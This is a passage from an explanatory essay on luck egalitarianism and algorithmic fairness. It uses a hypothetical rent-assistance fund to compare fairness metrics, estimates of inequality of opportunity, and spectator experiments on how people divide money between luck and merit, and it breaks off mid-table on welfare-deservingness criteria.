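The rules sound alike but can lead to opposite conclusions. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Long. In it, an algorithm grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and each paper deserves an A or a B.

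| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers graded A that deserved an A | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| Papers graded B that deserved a B | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |
| Papers deserving an A that got one | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
| Papers deserving a B that got one | 200 of 201 | 2 of 102 |

Each grade is correct two-thirds of the time for both groups, so the algorithm satisfies predictive value parity. But it severely violates equality of odds, because a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has about a 2% chance of getting an A, while a Muslim student who writes one is almost certain to get an A.

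Heidari and colleagues derive both rules from their requirement about advantage. For equality of odds, the steps are:

1. Assume that a person's label, Y, is her effort-based utility, and that the prediction, Ŷ, is what she actually receives.
2. Her advantage is then Ŷ − Y.
3. Compare people with the same effort-based utility, which now means the same label.
4. Y is the same for all of them, so their advantages follow the same pattern in every group only if their predictions do. This is equality of odds.

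Swapping the two assumptions gives predictive value parity. The prediction becomes the effort-based utility, and the label becomes what the person receives. The person's advantage is then Y − Ŷ, and among people with the same prediction, it has the same distribution in every group only if the label does.

Anyone who defends equality of odds this way assumes that everyone with the same label is equally accountable for it. On this assumption, if the label is falling behind on rent, Ana, who was laid off, is as accountable as Dev, who missed his shifts. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels often reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use the rule on these grounds without checking the assumption.

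Predictive value parity assumes instead that people are accountable for their predicted risk, and that what happens to them afterwards is luck. Heidari and colleagues compare this with drunk driving, where the law punishes equally dangerous drivers alike, although only some of them crash. Their other example is an online course that uses records of how students have studied to predict who will pass an oral exam. It seems fair to hold students responsible for how they studied. The assumption is much less plausible for the Allegheny County model, in which a past mental health crisis can raise a tenant's score.

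The proof for predictive value parity is also looser than Roemer's model, because it treats everyone with a favourable prediction as having the same rank. Suppose a model makes favourable predictions for 60% of men and 20% of women. A man in the middle of his group then gets a favourable prediction, but a woman in the middle of hers doesn't. Roemer would compare these two people with each other, whereas predictive value parity compares each with people who have the same prediction. The two comparisons match only if the model makes favourable predictions equally often in both groups.

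Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that no model can satisfy both rules unless it predicts perfectly or the label is equally common in every group. Heidari and colleagues find this less troubling than it sounds because the rules rest on different views of what people are accountable for, and usually at most one is right in a given setting. Both views may be wrong for the rent fund, since neither falling behind on rent nor the risk of doing so shows who was responsible.

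The principle yields simpler rules under simpler assumptions. Statistical parity, which requires every group to get favourable decisions at the same rate, follows if everyone has the same effort-based utility. Equal accuracy for every group follows if any error counts as an advantage, so this rule doesn't distinguish an underpaid employee from an overpaid one.

Heidari and colleagues also proposed a measure that leaves out effort, so nobody has to estimate it. The measure is used to choose the model that makes the lowest group average of utility as high as possible, within a limit on prediction errors. This is close to one of the alternatives Roemer allowed, but averaging over everyone in a group removes the comparison between people of equal effort. Heidari and colleagues tried the measure on crime predictions for 1,994 US communities. An existing method soon made the errors similar for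 both groups but left the disadvantaged group much worse off than the new measure did. This illustration shows that equal errors can go with bad results, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers invented the utility functions.

### The justifier and the claim differentiator

Later work replaced "effort" with a more general term. Loi and colleagues use three variables. U is the benefit or harm a person receives, G is a socially important group such as race or gender, and J, the justifier, is whatever makes unequal results just. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that people with the same J have the same expected benefit in every group:

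E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

J brings the distinction between choice and circumstance into the rule. Loi and colleagues leave it to a theory of justice to specify J, which could be need, merit or responsibility.

In one example from Loi and colleagues, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The benefit, U, is the cash, and the only thing that justifies receiving it, J, is that the child would drop out. Since J is the label and U is the decision, the principle becomes equality of odds. In another example, a company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars after assessing their risk of a fatal crash. Here U is survival and J is the company's advice, on the view that drivers who ignored a warning have a weaker complaint. The principle then becomes predictive value parity. The view about warnings comes from Scanlon, although he thought a warning mattered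 only if the other precautions were good enough. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this theory of justice to fit the rule.

A fund could set J to a tenant's degree of responsibility if it could measure it. Even then, the formula would require little. Suppose the fund judges 40 women and 60 men blameless and pays half of each group. The fund would satisfy the formula even if all the men it refuses had parents who drank and all the men it pays did not. Loi and colleagues count an inequality as unfair only if it follows a socially important group. They treat any other inequality as luck, like being born on an odd-numbered day, which may make the result unjust but doesn't make the procedure unfair. Luck egalitarians, by contrast, object to unchosen disadvantage whether or not the people who share it form a socially important group.

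The fund would also pass if it paid every tenant it held responsible and none of the blameless ones, because the formula compares women with men at each level of responsibility but does not require blameless tenants to do better than the others. A fund that ignores responsibility and picks tenants at random always passes too. Loi and colleagues present the formula as one condition that a fair procedure must meet, and leave the other conditions to the theory of justice that supplies J.

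*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) calls the same variable the claim differentiator. It is one of four choices in the paper's framework, along with how to measure benefit, which groups to compare, and which pattern of distribution is just. The table shows where the line between choice and circumstance falls under some standard rules.

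| Rule | Claim differentiator | Who should fare equally across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | None | Everyone |
| Conditional statistical parity | Attributes that the designer considers legitimate | People with the same attributes |
| Equality of odds | The label | People with the same outcome |
| Predictive value parity | The decision | People who received the same decision |

Of these criteria, only conditional statistical parity has an obvious place for responsibility. A fund could list "reason for losing the job" as a legitimate attribute and compare men who resigned with women who resigned. It would still have to find out why each person lost their job, and it would need a separate rule that people who resigned get less.

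The framework also reveals assumptions unrelated to responsibility. Suppose a bank approves the same share of men who would repay as of women who would repay. Baumann and colleagues point out that the bank assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that equality is worth having even if both groups end up worse off.

They use a cancer drug to show how equal treatment rates can backfire. Over the next year, a cured patient without side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. A hospital treats patients who have a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and patients from a minority group qualify less often. To treat both groups at the same rate, the hospital would have to give the drug to some minority patients with a lower chance, such as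 40%. Those patients would lose 0.48 years on average, compared with 0.4 if they were not treated.

Baumann and colleagues would let a designer replace equality with another pattern, such as doing as well as possible for the worst-off group or bringing every group up to a minimum. The minimum resembles the guaranteed floor that some luck egalitarians use to answer the harshness objection, but it applies to a group's average. Dev could become homeless while the average for men stayed well above the minimum.

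*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents this framework alongside the Allegheny County rental assistance system. The system's fairness target compared Black and white tenants who later became homeless. In the framework's terms, the claim differentiator was becoming homeless, which measures need rather than responsibility.

### Causal diagrams

The rules so far use only statistics about labels, predictions and groups. Causal methods also need a diagram of what affects what. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced a causal measure called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group.

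Suppose a law school admits applicants whose predicted first-year average is at least 3.7. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150 gets a prediction of 3.8. To test the decision, the school uses its diagram to estimate how studious he is from his grades and score. It then keeps his studiousness fixed, changes his race and sex, and recalculates the grades and score he would have had. If the new prediction is below 3.7, the decision was unfair.

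Both the list of traits to change and the causal diagram separate choice from circumstance. The school treats studiousness as belonging to the applicant because no arrow in the diagram runs to it from race or sex. But low wages caused by discrimination could put a family under stress and make it harder for a child to study. Adding an arrow for this effect makes studiousness partly a circumstance, and the school can't tell from grades or test scores which diagram is right.

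A more permissive version treats some causal paths from circumstance to outcome as legitimate. A designer might accept an effect of gender on admission that runs through the choice of subject but reject one that runs through a teacher's prejudice. Judging paths rather than whole features separates choice from circumstance more precisely, but it requires more decisions. In Dev's case, someone would have to decide separately whether to accept the path from his parents' drinking to his own, the path from his drinking to his missed shifts, and any path from his childhood to his employer's opinion of him.

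### Where the measures and the ideal disagree

Philosophers have found cases where counterfactual fairness and luck egalitarianism conflict. In one, an employer wants an intern who is fluent in Spanish and gives applicants a language test. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but many Hispanic students also speak it at home. The test violates counterfactual fairness because some Hispanic students who never took Spanish would have scored lower if they had not been Hispanic. Luck egalitarians could still accept the test, since everyone had the chance to learn Spanish.

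That verdict is open to doubt. If two students both chose French but one speaks Spanish at home, only the Spanish speaker can get the internship. Under Cohen's original test, the other student has no complaint because she could have avoided the disadvantage, but under the compensation principle she does, because she made an equal effort. The case shows that a measure can conflict with one version of the ideal, but luck egalitarians would have to agree on that version before they could accept the verdict.

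A second case has the opposite fault. A law school wants a criterion that race does not affect, so it admits applicants who took a pre-law course. The applicants come from two colleges with the same racial mix, but only one college offered the course, and it introduced the course after the applicants had enrolled. The school satisfies counterfactual fairness while rejecting half its applicants for not taking a course they couldn't have taken. It could fix this by adding "college attended" to the list of traits to change, but only if someone noticed the problem.

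The third case concerns how much of a person's life a system should consider. A bank decides which business loans to insure by predicting how well each owner will manage in the near future. Frank has made reckless decisions for years but is about to have a sensible spell. Rita has always been careful but is about to make one bad mistake. The bank predicts both correctly and insures only Frank. Rita's mistake then ruins her business and a meteorite ruins Frank's, but he ends up better off because he is insured. The bank satisfied the measure because it judged both owners on their own decisions, yet it favored the more reckless one. Many luck egalitarians would call this unfair because they judge people on their whole record of choices. A rent fund that considers only the most recent job loss could make the same mistake with a tenant who resigned once after twenty careful years.

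A method can also fail a fairness measure when its result is harmless. Suppose a hospital has two doses of a drug for two patients and divides them to produce the most total health. The best division happens to be one dose each, which leaves the patients equally healthy. The method fails counterfactual fairness because the hospital would have given both doses to one patient if his body had responded better. Luck egalitarians who object only to inequalities would not object to this result.

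Counterfactual fairness may still be useful despite these cases, but a designer who adopts it for luck egalitarian reasons would need to check that her setting isn't like one of them. That check requires the judgments about choice and luck that the measure seemed to replace.

### Rules that don't ask who was responsible

Two papers from 2026 avoid those judgments. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* gives each person a starting level of well-being and tries to make people equal after the allocation, whatever the reason for their starting level. One of its examples is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs a phone-based health programme for new mothers. The charity can make only a limited number of extra calls each week and wants to use them to bring groups with low engagement up to the level of the others.

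In the paper's procedure, people take turns choosing. At first only those with the lowest starting level choose. Others join once everyone already choosing has caught up with them.

Suppose the rent fund has kept its four tenants housed and now has eight vouchers, each worth a week's rent. Dev has no savings, Carla has enough for one week, Ana for three and Ben for five. Dev takes the first voucher, which brings him level with Carla. The two then take turns until both have three weeks covered, and Ana joins them.

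| Tenant | Weeks covered at the start | Vouchers | Weeks covered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The fund needs data only on what each tenant has. A luck egalitarian would object that Ben may have five weeks' rent because he saved while Dev spent his wages on drink. The rule does not reward Ben's restraint, and if the fund applied it every year, he would have less reason to save.

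The rule is also harder to apply when people value things differently. In one of the paper's examples, four identical items go to two people. The first starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, while the second starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. If the second person gets one item, she reaches 20. She values the first person's three items at 30, so she thinks he has 31. Even if she ignores one of his items, as fair-division rules often allow, he still has 21 and she envies him. Every other way of handing out all four items also leaves someone envious even after ignoring one item. The turn-taking procedure therefore guarantees only a weaker standard, under which she must also ignore some of the items that made up for his lower start. The procedure also assumes that the agency knows everyone's starting level and can compare them. That is reasonable for minutes spent on a phone programme, but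 much less so for hardship in general.

The rule in *Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) needs even less information. It is meant for cases such as public housing, where the agency knows only how people rank the homes on offer. If one family ranks a home fourth and another ranks it second, the family that ranks it fourth has the stronger claim, unless that family gets a home it prefers. This is because a family facing its fourth choice is already doing badly. When two families rank a home equally, a lottery or time on the waiting list decides. An allocation that respects all these claims always exists.

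Applicants can manipulate the rule, however. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer flat A, then B, then C, while Carla prefers B, then A, then C, and ties go to Ana first and Ben second. If all three are honest, Ana gets B, Carla gets A and Ben gets C. If Ben pretends that B is his first choice and A his second, his claim to A becomes stronger and he gets it. The honest result is also wasteful, because Ana and Carla would both rather swap. Ekici and colleagues prove that no rule that meets their standard can prevent such manipulation in every case, and that the standard sometimes conflicts with efficiency.

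Once an agency has decided who may enter a lottery, applicants can't improve their chances by lying. Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that a law firm hiring paralegals choose its interviewees at random from everyone with the required certificate. The firm gets people who can do the job and doesn't have to work out how much of each applicant's record is her own doing. A rent fund could draw at random from all tenants who face eviction and can't pay, so Dev would have the same chance as Ana. If the fund wanted to admit only tenants who were not at fault, it would still have to judge whether each tenant was at fault.

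## Statistical estimates of how much circumstance explains

Economists publish estimates of inequality of opportunity, which is the part of a country's inequality that people's circumstances predict. *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility* (Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a database of 72 countries, gives the newest estimate for the United States, 41.6% of income inequality. Because of how economists calculate this number, a fund that wants to know whether tenants caused their own trouble would be wrong to read it as the share of a typical tenant's hardship that she did not choose.

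### From types to a percentage

The calculation has two steps. Economists first sort people into types by their recorded circumstances and replace each person's income with the average for her type. This removes all inequality within types and leaves only the inequality between them. They then divide what is left by the inequality of the actual incomes:

share = inequality of type averages ÷ inequality of actual incomes

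Suppose a country has six people, and the only recorded circumstance is whether their parents finished secondary school.

| Person | Parents finished school | Income | Average for type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | Yes | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Jack | Yes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Kim | Yes | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Lena | No | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Mo | No | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Omar | No | $10,000 | $30,000 |

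The best-known measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, depends on the average gap between two people's incomes, relative to the average income. Six people form 15 pairs, and the gaps between their actual incomes add up to $380,000. If everyone had the average income for their type, nine pairs would differ by $20,000 and the other six would not differ, for a total of $180,000. The average income is $40,000 in both cases, so the share is 180 ÷ 380, or 47%.

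Economists also use the mean log deviation, which divides the mean income by each person's income and averages the logarithms of the results. It comes to 0.159 for the actual incomes and 0.032 for the type averages, so the share is only 20%. This measure is very sensitive to low incomes like Omar's, which averaging within each type removes. Both percentages are correct, but they rely on different measures of inequality. For the United States, Ferreira and colleagues get 41.6% with the Gini coefficient and 15.2% with the mean log deviation, using the same people and types.

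The mean log deviation divides exactly into inequality between types and inequality within them, so if 20% is between types, the other 80% is within them. The Gini coefficient doesn't divide exactly, so subtracting a Gini-based share of 41.6% from 100% doesn't give the share within types. Attributing the remainder to effort is also a philosophical mistake.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Suppose Omar's mother was seriously ill throughout his childhood, and the survey didn't ask about it. The effect on his income would count as inequality within his type. Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023) point out in *The roots of inequality* that inequality within types reflects both effort and unrecorded circumstances. With enough data, adding a relevant circumstance can raise the share of inequality attributed to circumstance but not lower it, so economists treat the usual estimate as a lower bound.

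Niehues and Peichl (2012), in *Bounds of Unfair Inequality of Opportunity*, proposed an upper bound for countries where surveys follow the same people for years. Their method, in outline, is:

1. Use a person's earnings in several other years to estimate her steady level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone.
2. Calculate how much of the inequality in the year of interest these steady levels predict.

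A person's birthplace, parents and inborn talent don't change, so her steady level reflects them whether or not anyone recorded them. It also reflects any ambition or laziness that lasts for years, so the estimate of how much circumstance explains is likely to be too high.

*Lower and upper bound estimates of inequality of opportunity for emerging economies* (Hufe, Peichl and Weishaar, 2021) applies a similar method to twelve countries. The table gives both bounds for individual earnings or income, measured by the mean log deviation.

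| Country and survey year | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 16% | 33–36% |
| Germany, 2009 | 28–30% | 47–62% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 22% | 72% |
| Russia, 2017 | 11% | 58% |
| Argentina, 2015 | 9% | 56% |
| Chile, 2009 | 16% | 48% |
| Peru, 2010 | 26% | 40% |
| Mexico, 2009 | 13% | 17% |

The data for Argentina are consistent with circumstances explaining almost none of income inequality or more than half of it. The survey recorded only sex, year of birth and place of birth, so the lower bound on the share explained by circumstances was very unlikely to be high.

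Some differences in working hours and schooling are associated with people's fixed characteristics. Women in the data worked fewer paid hours than men, for example. Germany's upper bound is 47% if these differences count as effort and 62% if they count as circumstance, as Roemer would want. In the United States, the same choice changes the upper bound by only three points. The period over which earnings are measured matters more there. When Niehues and Peichl averaged each American's earnings over many years, the lower bound rose to 30% and the upper bound to 70–75%.

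Even the upper bound leaves out some bad luck. In their main estimates, Niehues and Peichl count luck and errors in the earnings data as individual responsibility. If Ana had earned a steady wage for years before her layoff, her steady level would be high, and most of her sudden loss would count as effort. The samples also exclude many people in her position, because they include only people who were working at each point studied.

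An upper bound estimated from one sample can also be far too low for the whole country. Hufe and colleagues found that circumstances could explain at most 9% of household income inequality in their 2009 Mexican sample. Ferreira and colleagues, using a different survey from 2017, put the *lower* bound for Mexico at 29% on the same measure. Incomes in the earlier sample were much more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.53. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their figures to compare countries, because the surveys differ widely in whom they cover and which questions they include.

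### Letting an algorithm choose the types

Unrecorded circumstances push estimates down, but sorting people into too many types pushes estimates up, a problem statisticians call overfitting. If circumstances had no effect on income in the earlier case of 1,000 past tenants sorted into 128 types, the type averages would still differ, because some of these tiny groups would happen to include more high earners. On average, about 13% of the variance in incomes would lie between types by chance.

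This happens with real surveys too. Hufe and colleagues had usable data on only 243 people in China. An ordinary regression attributed 16% of inequality in individual income there to circumstances. A lasso, a regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, attributed only 6%. In most of the countries they studied, though, unrecorded circumstances were the larger problem. On average, the ordinary estimate for individual income was 5.7 percentage points above the lower bound and 22.8 points below the upper bound.

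Before machine learning, researchers mostly chose the types by hand. They couldn't use every circumstance they knew about, since ten circumstances with three possible values each make 59,049 types. One researcher might keep parents' education and drop birthplace, while another did the reverse. Brunori and colleagues compared three earlier studies that ranked European countries using the same 2011 survey. The correlation between two of the rankings was only 0.09, so they hardly agreed.

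Brunori and colleagues let an algorithm called a regression tree choose instead:

1. Test whether each circumstance is related to income, with a stricter standard when there are more circumstances to test.
2. If none passes, stop. Otherwise pick the circumstance with the strongest evidence of a relationship.
3. Split the sample in two at the point where the evidence of a difference between the halves is strongest.
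4. Repeat the process within each half until no further split passes the test.

The groups at the ends of the branches are the types. A tree might first separate people by their father's occupation and then split only the children of manual workers by where they were born. Small changes in the sample can produce a very different tree, so Brunori and colleagues also grew forests of 200 trees. They grew each tree on a random sample of about 60% of the people and made only some of the circumstances available at each split. The forest's prediction for a person is the average of the trees' predictions.

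Each method was fitted to two-thirds of each country's sample and tested on how well it predicted incomes in the other third. Across 31 European countries, the errors of a standard regression were 7.8% larger than those of the forests, and the errors of single trees were 2.2% larger. The regression gave higher estimates of inequality of opportunity than the forests in 21 countries. It put Sweden and the Netherlands about level with Germany and France, whereas the forests put them well below. A method with types chosen by hand gave lower estimates than the forests in 20 countries.

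Forests reduce the errors that come from choosing types badly, which improves the lower bound, but the estimate is still a lower bound because forests can't recover circumstances the survey didn't cover. They also tend to give estimates that are too low in small samples, where they miss real differences between groups. *Educational Inequality of Opportunity and Mobility in Europe* (2022), which applies several machine-learning methods to schooling, warns that bias in the prediction step may carry over into the final estimate.

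### Estimates for 72 countries

Ferreira and colleagues used forests on 196 household surveys from countries with two-thirds of the world's population. Each survey had to include at least five of seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, birthplace, and the education and occupation of each parent. On average, circumstances explained 40.9% of inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient. The table shows some of the latest results for household income.

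| Country and survey year | Share by Gini coefficient | Share by mean log deviation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2017 | 76.7% | 52.1% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| India, 2012 | 53.0% | 23.7% |
| China, 2018 | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| United States, 2014 | 41.6% | 15.2% |
| Sweden, 2019 | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 26.9% | 5.6% |

The paper is from January 2026 but uses older income data, and the American figure is based on people surveyed in 2014. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than any single percentage. Both measures put South Africa far above Denmark, but their estimates of how much circumstances matter in either country differ greatly.

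The choice of method also changes the estimate substantially in some countries. For Uzbekistan in 2016, a forest gives 39.5% and a single tree gives 20.8%. Ferreira and colleagues also report a measure closer to Roemer's model, which compares people at the same rank within their types. It gives 41.7% for the United States, almost the same as the forest, but 19.9% for Uzbekistan.

Estimates based on household income make sex look unimportant because they assume that everyone in a household is equally well off, even a wife with no money of her own. When Hufe and colleagues studied individual incomes instead, the lasso kept sex as a predictor in most countries, including Argentina, China and Russia.

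The share of inequality explained by circumstance can also differ between countries where circumstances create similar gaps. The Gini coefficient of the type averages is almost identical in Austria and Australia, at 0.099 and 0.101. But the share is 35% in Austria and 28% in Australia, because incomes vary more among Australians with the same background. That extra variation does not reduce the disadvantage of coming from a poor family.

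Ferreira and colleagues also estimate how much each circumstance contributes. Father's education contributes most in the United States and India, ethnicity in South Africa, and birthplace in China. They warn that these contributions are not causal. Educated fathers also tend to have more money and live in better neighbourhoods, so the figures don't measure how much a child would gain if only her father's education changed. A government could still use them to see which groups are furthest behind and then look for the reasons.

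### Two people of the same type

In the six-person country, Lena earns $50,000 and Omar $10,000, and both have parents who left school early. Suppose Lena took evening classes for years while Omar kept missing work to go fishing. Most luck egalitarians would then say that much of the gap reflects their choices.

Now suppose Omar took the classes instead, qualified just as his industry collapsed, and then fell ill. Lena went fishing, but her uncle owns the company. The gap between them is now almost entirely due to luck. The incomes and types are the same as before, so the estimate is still 47%.

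Better statistics cannot fix this as long as Lena and Omar belong to the same type, because the first step of the calculation gives them both an income of $30,000 and so removes whatever made their lives different. Their actual incomes affect the total that the economist divides by, but the reasons for those incomes do not.

An individual share can't be reliably calculated by dividing the type's gap from the national average by the person's own gap, either. Omar's income is $30,000 below the national average and his type's average is $10,000 below it, which suggests that circumstances explain a third of his shortfall. But Lena earns $10,000 more than the national average although her type's average is $10,000 below it, so circumstances would explain minus 100% of her advantage, which is meaningless. Even for Omar, a third is only the part associated with one recorded circumstance. The rest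 could be due to idleness, illness or anything else.

There may not even be a true individual share to find. If income is the product of circumstance and effort, as in the earlier example of Ed, Flo, Gus and Hana, a person with little of either has a low income because of both together. The missing dollars can't be divided between the two causes, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

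A rent fund might wrongly apply the national estimate to each tenant, treating 41.6% of every debt as bad luck and paying that share. Ana and Dev would each get $832 of the $2,000 they need, and both would lose their homes. If the fund used the mean log deviation instead, each would get $304. The percentage is the same for everyone in the country, so it gives the fund no reason to treat Ana and Dev differently. A low percentage wouldn't weaken Dev's claim to help either. Circumstances predict little of Denmark's inequality, but a terrible childhood may still have caused nearly all of some Danes' troubles.

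### What richer data would change

Better records of people's circumstances would bring the lower bound closer to the truth. Suppose Ivy and Lena grew up near a good school and the other four people did not. Adding this circumstance creates four types. Ivy and Lena are each the only member of their type, Jack and Kim average $40,000, and Mo and Omar average $20,000. The share of inequality attributed to circumstance, measured by the Gini coefficient, rises from 47% to 89%, although nobody's income has changed. With six people this could easily be overfitting, but if the same pattern held for six million, much of what had looked like effort would be associated with where people grew up.

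More detailed family records have a similar effect. Ferreira and colleagues quote 2025 research in which Adermon, Brandén and Nybom used Swedish administrative data and found that family background accounts for substantially more of the inequality when researchers use many circumstances, or compare siblings, than when they look only at the link between parents' and children's incomes. Sibling comparisons capture influences that siblings share, including ones surveys don't cover, but miss circumstances that differ within a family, such as birth order or a child's age when a parent lost a job.

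Genetic data could raise the lower bound too, if they improved the predictions. They would change the upper bound much less, because a person's steady earnings already reflect the lasting effects of genes, which don't change. To lower the upper bound, researchers would need to identify which lasting differences between people are effort. Genetic data can't settle that. If a gene associated with persistence made someone work harder, people would still disagree about whether she deserved the extra pay. Rawls would call the gene part of the natural lottery, while a society that doesn't count talent as a circumstance would treat the same income as earned.

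Even perfect data would not settle the dispute between compatibilists such as Roemer and people who accept the regress argument. *Educational Inequality of Opportunity and Mobility in Europe* points out that if circumstances predicted everyone's outcome perfectly, inequality of opportunity would make up 100% of total inequality. That result would be equally consistent with both views.

A few facts about each job loss would help the rent fund more than a better national estimate. A letter from Ana's employer confirming the layoff would be stronger evidence that she didn't choose it than anything in her parents' tax returns. Dev's attendance record and medical notes would show that he drank and missed shifts, but the fund would still have to decide whether he could have done otherwise.

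## Controlled experiments with people and language models

Medical notes and attendance records can show that Dev drank and missed shifts, but someone still has to decide how much this should count against him. Researchers have studied how people make such decisions by asking them to divide money between strangers or choose which stranger gets a kidney. In 2026 they gave similar tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rent fund might hope to adopt whatever rule most people accept, or to use a model that agrees with people to read its applications.

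### How people divide a stranger's bonus

Many of these experiments use spectators, who divide money between two other people and keep none of it, so their own interests don't affect the decision. In an early version with students in Los Angeles, spectators divided earnings roughly in proportion to what each worker had produced. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, ran a much larger experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* describes the procedure:

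1. Two workers on an online platform do the same small job. Both earn a small fixed payment, and one of them also earns a $6 bonus.
2. A spectator learns why that worker has the bonus. In the luck version, the worker won a lottery. In the merit version, the worker was the more productive of the two.
3. The spectator can leave the bonus where it is, move $1.50 of it to the other worker, or give them $3 each.

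In a third version, the bonus again came from a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved disappeared. An equal split left each worker with only $2. The researchers paid the workers whatever the spectators decided.

The researchers used a Gini coefficient to measure the inequality each spectator left between the workers, scaled so that 0 means an equal split and 1 means one worker kept everything. The average was 0.37 in the luck version, 0.68 in the merit version and 0.42 when redistribution was costly. Changing the source of the bonus from luck to merit therefore raised inequality about six times as much as making redistribution costly.

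*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) sorts people into three groups. Egalitarians split money equally between workers even when one was more productive. Libertarians accept an unequal split even when it came from a lottery. Meritocrats accept an unequal split that reflects performance but not one that reflects luck.

Each spectator saw only one version, so nobody can tell which of these views a particular person holds. The researchers work out the share of people holding each view by comparing groups. Suppose 70% of spectators leave a gap in the merit version and 40% leave one in the luck version. Then 30% are egalitarians, 40% are libertarians, and the 30-point difference is the share of meritocrats.

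Il Sole 24 Ore puts the worldwide shares at about 50% meritocrats, about 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. The libertarian share seems to be based on a narrower definition, and may include only people who let the lottery winner keep everything. At least 37% of spectators left some gap in the luck version, since the average score was 0.37 and no single decision can score above 1.

A meritocrat in this sense isn't necessarily a luck egalitarian, because the merit version rewards productivity, which depends on talent as well as effort, and Rawls would have counted talent as luck. A 2007 experiment that Almås and colleagues describe came closer to separating choice from luck. Students chose how much to invest, and the researchers assigned each of them a rate of return. The students then divided the proceeds in pairs, knowing how much each person had invested and at what rate.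 A substantial number held each of the three views, so some students would not have compensated anyone for a low rate, and others would not have let anyone receive less for investing little.

### Disagreement about luck

The 60 countries differed mainly in whether people thought inequality caused by luck was fair. The economist Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that spectators in Norway left the smallest gaps and spectators in China the largest. Norwegians usually shared out a lottery bonus, while Chinese spectators were much more likely to let the winner keep it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a news release about the study's publication in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. The meritocratic view was most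 common in democratic countries that are richer, more equal and more individualistic.

An earlier comparison of the United States and Norway, which Almås and colleagues summarise, found similar shares of meritocrats in both countries. They differed mainly because the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians. A country can therefore have a much smaller welfare state than another even if its people are no keener on rewarding merit.

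Attitudes to luck also differ between places when the people affected are children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway. Two children did the same task, but only one received money for it, and an adult could equalise their earnings. The Norwegians were far more inclined to do so.

These results bear on the idea that society should compensate people for bad luck, which usually seems the less controversial half of responsibility-sensitive fairness. A Norwegian meritocrat would probably think Ana's layoff gives her a claim on the fund. A spectator who lets lottery winners keep their money might not. But the experiment can't show how that spectator would treat Ana, because the worker missed only a $6 bonus, while Ana could lose her home.

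Tungodden also pointed out that "luck" means different things in different places, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. Spectators who read the same sentence about a lottery may therefore have had different ideas of what happened.

People can also disagree about a policy because they have different beliefs about the facts. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide think luck does more than merit to create inequality. These beliefs and people's views about fairness both help explain their attitudes to redistribution. Two meritocrats could therefore agree about the lottery and still disagree about the rent fund, because one thinks most unemployed people were unlucky and the other thinks most didn't try.

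### Choices without a real alternative

In an experiment published in 2022, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues examined how much choice people must have before spectators hold them responsible. Some workers had a nominal choice between options that were not meaningfully different. Others had a forced choice, because the alternative was too poor to be a serious option. In both cases, spectators accepted more inequality than when the workers had no choice.

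This is hard to reconcile with most philosophical accounts of responsibility. Scanlon, for example, thinks a choice counts against someone only if the options were good enough. People who choose between two identical lotteries have no more chance to avoid a loss than people whom an experimenter assigns to one.

The finding suggests that people would judge some tenants too severely. Ben's form would say that he resigned even if he left the warehouse because his manager hit him, and Carla's would say that she gave up work even if her only alternative was to leave her father alone all day. If a fund asked members of the public to decide such cases, they might give the word "chose" more weight than the tenants' options justified.

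Andre (2021) found a related problem in an experiment on judgments of merit. Some people recognised that circumstances influence what others choose but did not correct for it, because they couldn't know what would have happened under equal circumstances. The same problem arose with Adam and Beatrice, whose efforts depended on how talented they were. People can reasonably be unsure how Dev would have behaved if his parents had been sober, but if they respond by judging him only on what he did, they are in effect assuming that his childhood made no difference.

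### The criteria for deserving help

Social scientists have also used surveys to study which claimants people think deserve help. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) relies on a theory that the sociologist Wim van Oorschot developed from surveys in several countries and later set out with Femke Roosma. According to this theory, people in Western countries judge welfare claimants by five criteria, whose initials spell CARIN.

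| Criterion | What people consider | How it might affect the rent fund |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether the claimant caused the need | Ana does better than Dev |
| Attitude | Whether the claimant seems grateful | A polite applicant does better than an angry one |
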